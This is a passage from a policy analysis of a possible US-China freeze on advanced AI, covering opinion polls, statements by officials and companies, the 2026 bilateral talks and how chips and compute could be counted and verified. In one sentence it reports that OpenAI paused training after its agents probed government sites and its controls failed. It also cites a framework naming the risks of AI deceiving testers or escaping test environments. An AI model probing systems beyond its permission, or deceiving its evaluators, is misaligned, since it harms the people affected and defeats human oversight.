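These results are weaker evidence than they seem that Americans would give up their lead for safety, because most of the questions make caution too easy to choose. In the 2024 survey, the careful approach meant keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone mainly worried about China could choose it for that reason. Reuters and Ipsos asked which of two goals mattered more, and did not suggest that the United States would fall behind if it chose safety.

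In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 73% of respondents put safety ahead of leading the world, but only 55% thought a slowdown would be good. At least 18% therefore chose safety without endorsing a slowdown. They may think companies can make AI safer without slowing down.

Change Research's question is the most useful of the four because it includes the possible loss of America's lead. Even so, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though they were less keen than Democrats and independents. The firm had asked a similar question in March 2025, and majorities in each party wanted stricter rules even if those rules might make American companies less competitive. But voters in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development. Stricter rules are a much smaller sacrifice than a freeze, because companies could still build better systems under them. In the later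 question, the country would only "potentially" cede its lead, which is easier to accept than a certain loss.

### How much people care about leading

Most Americans consider leadership in AI important when pollsters ask about it separately. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 37% gave it a 10. The answers were almost the same when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China led.

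In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 43% thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead, and another 34% thought it was somewhat important. The total of 77% is close to RAND's 72%. Pew's 43% looks much lower than RAND's figure mostly because the two organisations counted different answers.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) also separates two motives, wanting America to lead in AI and worrying that China will. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, even after allowing for age, sex and education, but they were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND concludes that worry about China comes from the wider rivalry between the countries and has little to do with AI. If so, better relations with China might increase support for a freeze more than explaining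 the technology would.

The public ranks competition below several other goals. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly under half said it was highly important for the government to compete with China on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and the same share wanted it to protect American workers.

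In the CBS News survey, most people wanted AI to slow down, and most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, so some people held both views. A country can slow down and still develop AI faster than its rival only if the rival is already slow or slows down too. A freeze in place would partly satisfy people who want both, because the United States would keep its lead. CBS News did not offer that option, so how many would choose it is unknown.

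### Who Americans think is ahead

A freeze that protects an American lead appeals only to people who believe that lead exists, and most Americans don't. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36% think China is more advanced in AI and 12% think the United States is. Among people who gave an opinion, 55% put China ahead and 18% put the United States ahead. According to most of the specialists' estimates given earlier, the best Chinese models are six or seven months behind. In the table, each party includes people who lean towards it.

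| Group | Leading is extremely or very important | US is ahead | About equal | China is ahead | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 12% | 18% | 36% | 33% |
| Republicans | 54% | 17% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Democrats | 34% | 9% | 16% | 43% | 32% |
| Men | 50% | 18% | 22% | 31% | 29% |
| Women | 36% | 7% | 14% | 41% | 37% |

Beliefs about who is ahead complicate every poll about giving up the lead. Someone who thinks China is already ahead may answer the Change Research question as if the United States had no lead to lose, so stricter rules would seem to sacrifice little. The same belief would make a freeze less appealing, because the freeze would seem to lock in China's lead. An American president could therefore negotiate a freeze that favoured the United States and still have trouble winning public support for it.

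Telling voters about the American lead could help or backfire. Republicans and men are more likely than Democrats and women to think the United States is ahead, and they care more about leading. Perhaps people value a lead more once they think they have it, and would be more reluctant to risk it. Or Republicans and men may be more confident in their country and more competitive for unrelated reasons. Pew asked people for their opinions without giving them any information, so its data can't separate these explanations.

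The public also failed to see a clear American lead in an earlier survey. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, asked Americans to rate either U.S. or Chinese AI research against that of other industrialised countries. Of those who rated the United States, 46% called its research above average or the best in the world, compared with 52% of those who rated China. Because no respondent compared the two countries directly, these figures are not a baseline for Pew's.

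### A question that states the American lead

In a 2024 poll reported in TIME, the AI Policy Institute asked voters how the United States should use its advantage in the AI race. Of the 2024 questions, this one comes closest to stating who is ahead. Half wanted to use the advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and requiring tests. Only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China.

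In this survey, people who had just heard that the United States was ahead preferred restraint by about two to one, but under that option the United States would use its lead to control everyone, including China. The question did not mention what China would want in return or whether it would obey. A freeze agreement would give the United States less control over China and require more trust. The survey also did not ask a version of the question in which China was ahead, so the 50% support for restraint could reflect the stated lead or just a general preference for safety.

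### When the rival has to stop too

Polls on arms control give a better idea of how Americans respond to limits that bind both sides. In July and August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland asked 1,202 adults about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. An international agency would enforce the ban. Participants first read a briefing and arguments for and against it, which experts from each side of the debate had reviewed.

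One argument against the treaty was that the United States would restrict itself and give its enemies an advantage. Between 60% and 64% of participants found each opposing argument convincing. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing, such as the risk of the weapons getting out of control, so at least a third must have found arguments on both sides convincing. In the end 74% supported the treaty, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Support had been 81% in 2024.

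This result is encouraging for a freeze because participants had heard a fairly strong version of the main objection. But the treaty covers one kind of weapon that few people expect to use, and it would not hold back chatbots, medical research or pension fund shares. Participants also weren't told which country was ahead in autonomous weapons.

Support for negotiating is higher still. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that 84 to 88% of Americans favoured arms control talks with Russia and China, with little difference between the political parties. Respondents knew little about particular agreements. Talks don't commit a country to anything, so these figures are probably an upper limit on support for any deal that results.

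The nuclear freeze debate shows that support can shrink once people think about the terms. In May 1982, a New York Times/CBS News poll found that most Americans favoured a freeze by both superpowers, but that most would oppose it if it left the Soviet Union somewhat stronger. This is the closest precedent for an AI freeze, because the pollsters kept the proposal the same and changed only who would come out ahead. Voters who decided on state freeze measures that November did not have to consider which side would gain.

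If Americans reason about AI as they did about missiles, Pew's figures are bad news for supporters of a freeze. Three times as many people think China is ahead as think the United States is. But a third have no opinion, and a campaign could persuade them either way. Even a popular freeze may not become policy. Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze and still won re-election easily in 1984.

### Trust in international oversight

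A freeze would need someone to oversee it, and RAND's survey also covered this. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) analyses the answers. On a 10-point scale, 78% of respondents gave a rating of 6 or more for how important it was that a responsible body monitor the most capable AI systems. RAND then asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems.

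The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose someone, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans want their country to lead and also trust international bodies to oversee AI. The evidence for that trust is weaker than it sounds, because a public-private partnership could be entirely American and a multinational one could consist of the United States and its allies. Managing an AI system is also different from inspecting a rival's data centres.

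The more interesting result is about who chooses what. Sargent and colleagues estimated how each attitude changed the odds of picking an option instead of "none of the above", holding other attitudes, age, income and sex constant. Their coefficients imply these changes for each extra point on the rating scale:

| One point more on | Odds of choosing a multinational partnership | Odds of choosing the US government |
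|---|---|---|
| Importance of monitoring AI | +23% | +12% |
| Importance of American leadership | +18% | +26% |
| Concern about Chinese leadership | No clear effect | +14% |

People who care about American leadership are thus more likely to choose either option, perhaps just because they have more opinions about AI. People concerned about China are more likely to support the American government and private firms, but not more likely to support a multinational partnership. Sargent and colleagues suggest that governments may have to ease the wider tension with China before the American public accepts oversight by institutions outside the United States.

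The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey is another reason for caution about the word "international". In it, 55% of voters supported coordinating AI standards with allies and 26% opposed it, while 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats wanted export controls to keep AI technology from adversaries. A coalition against China could easily combine both policies.

### Experiments on messages and terms

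Polls taken at different times, with different wording, can't show what causes people to support an agreement. An experiment can, because researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. Zhang and Dafoe ran one on the arms race between the United States and China. Everyone read that the two countries were investing billions in AI for weapons, surveillance and cyber operations. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

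- a call by a national security official for heavy investment to stay ahead of China
- a warning from Elon Musk that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war
- a similar warning from Stephen Hawking, with an appeal to use AI for the good of all people

All of them then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

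People leaned slightly towards agreeing with both military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so support for one predicted almost nothing about support for the other. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Otherwise the articles made little difference, and Zhang and Dafoe found no message that did much to raise support for cooperation. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who now use AI every week might react differently. But it suggests that many people won't see a conflict between racing and cooperating unless someone explains it to them.

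Two more recent experiments also failed to change attitudes towards cooperation on advanced AI. One led participants through the question of whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligence, and the other asked them to imagine being president during a crisis with China. The experiments had only 39 and 40 participants. With about 20 people in each group, a message has to shift the average answer by about 0.9 standard deviations to have a good chance of being detected, and few messages have effects that large.

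The biggest experiment covers China and Europe as well. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. They used a conjoint design, in which people compare two invented proposals and choose one. Each proposal for governing AI varied at random in four ways:

- how many of the world's 195 countries take part (40, 80, 120 or 160)
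- who writes it (the UN, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together)
- how enforcement works (global, multilateral, domestic or none)
- what it covers (general risks or one of five particular issues, including autonomous weapons and jobs)

Because each feature varies independently, researchers can measure its effect by counting how often people choose the proposals that include it. If people choose those proposals half the time, the feature makes no difference on average. In the preliminary results, people cared most about broad participation. They also wanted some enforcement, and in all six countries they preferred that the UN write the agreement.

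A freeze drafted by the United States and joined only by China would lack both the wide membership and the UN leadership that respondents preferred. The two governments might gain some public support by putting the deal under the UN, even if they settled the terms themselves. But in this experiment, "US leads" and "China leads" refer to which country writes the proposal, not which has the better AI. None of the proposals required a country to stop developing AI or accept a smaller share of the world's chips.

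### Relative gains, and an experiment on who leads

Research on trade offers better evidence on whether the public minds a rival gaining more. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-Group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, varied whether a trade policy helped or hurt Americans and whether it helped or hurt people in the partner country. American respondents cared more about gains to Americans. Some, who saw trade as a competition between countries, also wanted a relative advantage and preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that helped both.

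People in the leading country who have that attitude might prefer a freeze in place, while those in the trailing country would want an equal ceiling. But Mutz and Kim's experiment was about jobs lost to trade, which are a milder threat than losing control of AI, and it included no catastrophe that both countries would want to avoid. Gan's model implies that people who think a race is dangerous enough should accept a fairly small share.

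No experiment here compares support for an AI freeze between people told that their country is ahead and people told that it is behind. Such an experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could describe the same agreement to everyone, including its duration and inspections, but tell one group that the best American systems were six months ahead of China's, another that they were level and a third that they were six months behind. To have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference in support between any two groups, they would need about 1,600 people in each, or 4,800 altogether. They could also randomly vary whether China had to stop.

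Many Americans who read in the experiment that their country is ahead would not believe it, so researchers would need to ask them afterwards who they thought was ahead. The experiment would also need a Chinese version, because almost all of the polling described here comes from the country that is ahead, and the six-country survey did not ask Chinese respondents whether they would accept staying behind. Chinese respondents might be reluctant, though, to tell a foreign pollster that their government should stop trying to catch up.

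## What governments, companies and specialists say from ahead and from behind

Most Americans think China is ahead in AI or aren't sure who is. The people who would negotiate a freeze have firmer views, and often cite the race to justify their actions. On 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" about AI "because we are in the lead". He doubted that the two countries "would be having the same discussions" if China "were this far ahead of us", according to Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026), a blog post reproducing his remarks.

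Bessent could have meant that a China far ahead would see no need to talk, or that an America far behind would refuse to. The first reading doesn't explain why the United States sees a need to talk while it is ahead. If the second is right, China should be refusing now, but it isn't. One reason China is willing may be that the talks Bessent described were about keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors, which would not change who is ahead.

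### Washington

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution agrees with Bessent about the effect of the American lead, saying in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in it gives him more leeway to approve discussions. Chan also calls an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wide lead makes restraint easier for the leader, but so far the American lead has made talks easier and not restraint.

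Trump's statements have shifted. On 14 September he called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. On 26 September, two days after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, he promised "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that he would accept reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", and that the United States was "leading in AI by a lot" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

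The American lead can't explain why Trump warmed to guardrails, because he believed in it all along. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) mentions a likelier cause, a growing number of technology outages in the United States that led him to replace the White House cyber director. Voters from both parties had also just shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited data-centre building. No details of the guardrails have been published yet, but a freeze on compute would probably fail his test about trillions of dollars, since investors have priced AI companies on the assumption that they will keep growing.

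Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States is "obviously" ahead and "must stay ahead". That alone is compatible with a freeze in place, which would preserve the American lead. But he added that cyberattacks using AI come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American labs to "continue at the frontier". If China kept to a freeze, the attackers' newest models would stop improving too. So this is an argument against a freeze mainly if he expects China to cheat or attackers to find better uses for the models they already have.

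Members of Congress are further apart. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China. That is a good argument against stopping alone, but it is weaker if China stops too. In November, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said these steps could not wait until 2027.

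Flying home from Shenzhen, where he had also discussed nuclear limits with Xi and Vladimir Putin, Trump said it was very difficult for anyone to announce that they had 4,000 nuclear weapons and would give up half (何). A freeze would be a smaller concession, because the side that is ahead would keep everything it has.

### Anthropic's plan and the other companies

The September argument began with an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) lists the essay's three steps: outside evaluators inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally.

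Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the evaluators would have the same access as employees while a model was still in training, and could test whether it had crossed agreed danger thresholds. A model that showed one of the specified capabilities would trigger a checkpoint. This would restrict labs less than a freeze, since a lab whose models passed the tests could keep improving them.

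Amodei also wants measures aimed at China. He wants the United States to keep blocking sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, crack down on distillation and stop the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", but also that pacing AI development worldwide would need China's cooperation. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes both passages.

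The two programmes are compatible if a country can use its lead to slow down, as Amodei believes. Each month added to the lead then allows another month of safety work. Gan's model provides some support for this, because halving what the follower learns from the leader adds about three months to the time the follower needs to catch up. The difficulty comes at the third step, when the United States asks China to slow down as well. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused.

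Tighter controls could make China more or less likely to refuse a freeze. In the earlier example, where the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 3, a follower with slow growth gains from a freeze, so China should be more willing to sign one if it expects the controls to work. But it also has to believe that the other side wants an agreement for safety, and a plan that keeps the lead "as large as possible" makes that harder to believe. The Brussels Times quotes that phrase in an opinion article and points out that a slowdown by American labs alone would handicap them, while one that also bound China "would freeze the race while the American lead still exists".

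Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the idea. Employees of AI companies had their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, resisted. According to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026), Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had held back one of its own models.

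The Brussels Times calls the division commercial as much as philosophical, and the companies' interests lend this some support. Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest models, and a common slowdown would protect their position. Meta is behind them and would have to stay behind for longer. Nvidia makes its money from chips, so any limit on compute would reduce its sales, regardless of which customers were ahead.

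But a company's place in the race doesn't reliably predict its position. Musk's company is also behind the leaders, and he supports slowing down. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are, and that researchers needed to leave the "default path". Financial pressure could also push a company in either direction. Zhao notes that a lab may rush out products to impress investors, or scale back training when it can't pay for the compute. He concludes that financial pressure alone can't explain the calls for pacing.

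Companies have done less than they have said. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert in China, predicted that none would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". OpenAI did pause training of its latest models later that month (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*), but it did so after its own controls failed, and the pause did not depend on any rival doing the same. This is evidence that a leader will sometimes stop alone for a while, but it is little evidence of whether the leading companies would stop together.

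### Beijing's answers

Two days after Amodei's essay, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the calls to slow down. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, and called for "open and inclusive development". Western accounts often treat this as a refusal, but Zhao reads it more narrowly as a reply to Amodei's framing. On his reading, China has not stated a position on any particular way of pacing development.

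Other Chinese officials have stated their suspicions more clearly. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article the same weekend about countries that build up an advantage in AI and then cut others off from advanced technology in the name of national security. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, summarising the Washington Post, presents the article as part of the reaction to Amodei, though Chen may well have written it before the essay appeared. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of "containment provisions". Earlier, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another attempt at containment, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

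Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state outlet's version of a Global Times article, quotes Chinese commentators who see the same aim, containing China, behind both Amodei's slowdown and Johnson's opposition to a moratorium. Because this theory fits opposite American policies equally well, neither policy can be used to test it, and state media have their own reasons for spreading it. It still matters for a freeze, because if Beijing believes anything like it, no change of tone in Washington will make an offer look sincere, and the terms themselves would have to.

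These officials acknowledge the danger. In July Xi said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control", and in the same speech he objected to countries that put their own security above everyone else's. A Chinese technical committee has published a safety framework that names the risks of AI systems improving themselves, deceiving their testers or breaking out of test environments, but the framework is guidance and has no legal force. Concordia AI, a research group, found that Chinese researchers were publishing about 60% more papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026 than in June 2025. Over the past year, however, only five of China's ten leading developers had reported any safety evaluation results when they released a model.

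So China appears to share some of the fear that makes a freeze attractive, but it objects to rules written by the country that is ahead. In November, after the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries, another foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, as 曾 (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is built around open-source models and poorer countries.

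Chinese commentators gave a mirror image of Bessent's explanation for the talks, telling Asia Times (2026) in July that the Trump administration wanted a summit on AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. The two accounts can be reconciled. Like Powell's declining state, a leader that is still ahead but expects its lead to shrink has a good reason to negotiate early, while it can still get favourable terms.

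The Brussels Times gives reasons China might reject a slowdown. Its models seem to be closing the gap and it is adding power stations much faster than the United States, so a slowdown would limit it just as its advantages began to matter. The earlier figures on chips point the other way. China's decision probably depends more on which argument its planners find convincing than on which is right.

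Europe is a useful comparison because it is much further behind than China. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed pacing on 16 September, and eight member states backed a call at the United Nations for control of the most advanced models. A follower with little prospect of catching up gives up less by agreeing to stop, and Europe also has an AI law that contains some of the rules a slowdown would need. Europe's support for limits suggests that being behind does not by itself turn a government against them, and that its hopes of catching up matter more, though Europeans may just be more cautious about technology.

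### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September 2026, Bessent led what *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) describes as the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office.

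At the Washington summit on 24 September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, immediately said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

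Export controls on advanced chips were not on the summit agenda. The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* argues that the two sides can trade tariffs and rare earths but not AI capability, because both think it will decide which of them is more powerful. China seems to have wanted the controls discussed, however. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* says that Beijing was asking for looser controls and access to high-bandwidth memory, while the American requests were about cyberattacks and distillation. Tech Trenches is a personal blog that relays press reports, so it is a weak source. By its account, neither the leader nor the follower asked for a limit on both.

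Over the next two months, US officials said more about the dialogue and tightened chip controls. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to evaluate advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

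In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then announced an understanding that humans would always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI would not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Seven weeks earlier, the Pentagon had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

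The table sorts these events by their effect on the gap between the two countries.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Who is bound | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Dialogue and incident channel | Both | None |
| 16 November | Limits on renting advanced chips abroad | China | Meant to widen it |
| 19 November | Humans involved in military decisions | Both, by Bessent's account | Little or none |

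So far, the two governments have agreed only on things that don't affect their relative positions. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". A freeze would have to address competition, the one subject that both sides have kept out of the talks or handled on their own. It would also need a written text and a way to check compliance, and the Shenzhen understanding has neither. Someone hopeful about a freeze might still see these agreements as first steps, and Fudan University (2026) said after the May summit that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI were promising.

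A follower would also have to consider whether an American promise would last. The Geneva channel was gone within a year. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, doubts that the Republican losses in November will change Beijing's view of the United States much. She expects a limited increase in uncertainty, since Congress can hold hearings and investigations but the president still makes most of the decisions. Her assessment is reassuring about the next two years, but less so about a freeze meant to run past the next presidential election.

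### Would China sign?

Specialists disagree about what China wants from limits on AI. The National Institute for Public Policy, which also published criticisms of the SALT agreements, argues that China favours limits because it is behind, and that it would cheat on them. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States would have to pressure China to get a mutual deal.

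Both arguments start from China's position as the follower, and for many possible agreements they make the same prediction. China would turn down a freeze in place with strict inspections on either theory, because it couldn't cheat or because it couldn't catch up. Such a refusal would therefore settle nothing. The two theories come apart under other terms:

| Offer to China | If it wants limits it can cheat on | If it won't accept second place |
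|---|---|---|
| Freeze in place, weak inspection | Accepts | Refuses |
| Freeze in place, strict inspection | Refuses | Refuses |
| Equal ceiling, weak inspection | Accepts | Accepts |
| Equal ceiling, strict inspection | Refuses | Accepts |

The first and last rows are the informative ones. A country that plans to cheat won't mind an unfavourable ratio, because it doesn't intend to respect it, but a country that cares about its rank will object strongly. It would support Goldstein and Salib's view if China haggled over the ratio and hardly mentioned inspectors, and the National Institute for Public Policy's view if China accepted any ratio and fought every inspection.

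The last row needs some care because, on Coe and Vaynman's account, an honest state also has a reason to refuse strict inspections, since inspectors may learn what to attack. American negotiators could tell the two motives apart by offering inspections that reveal less, such as counting chips without looking at what they are computing. That should be easier to accept for a state worried about its security, but not for one planning to hide chips. Proposing freezes of different lengths would be a further test, because Goldstein and Salib's claim is about permanent second place. On their view, China might accept a two-year freeze even if it would refuse a twenty-year one.

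No government has publicly made China any of these offers, so the evidence for now is indirect. Chinese officials have asked for open development, access to technology and human control of AI, but they haven't proposed a cap on compute or capability. That counts somewhat against the idea that China favours limits because it is behind, though it could come to favour them if its position got worse.

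China's behaviour over American chips is stronger evidence of its intentions, because it is giving up compute. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence, but Bessent says they have ordered few of them while China tries to build its own. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", in the interview reported by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government resigned to second place would have little reason to turn down compute today for an industry that might catch up in the 2030s. Beijing may also just want to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off, but that too would suggest it intends to keep competing.

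The evidence that China would cheat on a limit is weaker than the accusation suggests. American agencies accuse Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, an accusation China's commerce ministry calls groundless, and smugglers have brought many chips into China. Both are ways around restrictions that the United States imposed and China never accepted. Inspectors would have to take seriously that Chinese companies can get chips and model outputs in secret, but this doesn't show how the Chinese government would treat a limit it had signed. The two AI understandings it has joined, in Lima and Shenzhen, don't show this either, because they included no way to check either side's compliance.

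### The few surveys of elites

Surveys could test some of this before any negotiation, but hardly anyone has surveyed the people who would decide. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, published one of the few surveys from China, a 2024 survey of about 510 students at Peking University and Tsinghua University. Many of the country's future officials and engineers study there. Most of the students expected AI to do more good than harm and wanted the government to regulate it, and about 60% thought China and the United States had to cooperate for AI to be safe.

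The survey result is mildly encouraging and fits the tone of Chinese officials, but it falls far short of support for a freeze. A student can agree that the countries must cooperate while expecting China to catch up first, and the survey took place before most of the events that led people to discuss a slowdown seriously. Students in their early twenties may also change their minds by the time they hold senior posts, or may already give the answers they think a future official should give.

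On the American side, the closest evidence is Qian's conversations in Washington. Surveys of AI researchers, such as those Roussel and colleagues use, cover how likely a catastrophe is but not what terms a rival should get. A few hundred interviews with legislative staff, military officers, diplomats and company executives would add a good deal, especially if they tested whether answers depend on who is ahead. Getting honest answers from serving Chinese officials would be much harder. Retired officials and the scholars who take part in unofficial talks between the two countries would be easier to reach, though they might repeat the official line.

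## Measuring and verifying compute

An offer to count China's chips without inspecting what they compute is worth making only if the count would be roughly accurate. Nobody has tried such a count with access to the buildings. Researchers have made surprisingly good progress using company accounts and satellite photographs, but their highest estimate of China's compute is still almost twice their lowest.

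### Chips, watts and operations

Chips are the easiest thing to count. To convert them into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second by the number an H100 can do. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed. Under a freeze, such a rule would determine how many new chips may replace an old one, so two governments could argue about it for as long as the SALT negotiators argued about heavy missiles.

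Electricity is a cruder measure. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre needs about twice the combined rated power of its chips, because the servers and the building add overhead. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts (MW). Power is simple to meter, but newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a party under a power limit could gain compute by replacing its old chips.

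For a training run, the number of operations is the number of chips times their speed, their utilisation and the running time. Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. Take 100,000 H100s, each capable of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and run them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

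A training run that takes three months on 100,000 chips takes a year on 25,000. A freeze on the stock of chips therefore limits how soon a run finishes, but does not by itself limit its size. A limit on FLOP also has to specify a precision, because an H100 does twice as many operations a second at 8 bits as at 16.

### The baseline declaration

Each party would begin by declaring the compute it holds on the starting date. In *Part III* of a series on AI chips that can prove how their owners use them, Aarne and Petrie (2025) call this step a census and would base it on chip makers' records. They expect the census to achieve high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own most of the chips. But they think it would be very hard to prove that a government has no secret data centre, because governments can pressure companies to falsify their records.

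Parties declaring their chips have reasons both to overstate and to understate how many they have. Under a freeze in place, a party that declares more chips than it has can buy the difference later. A party planning a secret programme would leave chips out. Inspectors can catch overstatement by asking to see the chips. Omissions are harder to catch because inspectors have no list of places to look.

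The declaration must also specify whose ceiling a rented chip counts towards. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, but most leading AI developers don't own the ones they use. If a rented chip counts towards its owner's country, a follower can keep adding compute by renting abroad.

### Production and sales records

Inspectors would next compare the declarations with what the factories made and sold. Outside researchers already do a rough version of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how they estimate chip numbers from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press.

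Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use these figures to estimate how many chips could be missing. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count, 15.7 million have a named corporate owner. Another 1.12 million are in China, with no breakdown by company. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. The estimates for named owners are also uncertain. Epoch AI puts Google's own chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

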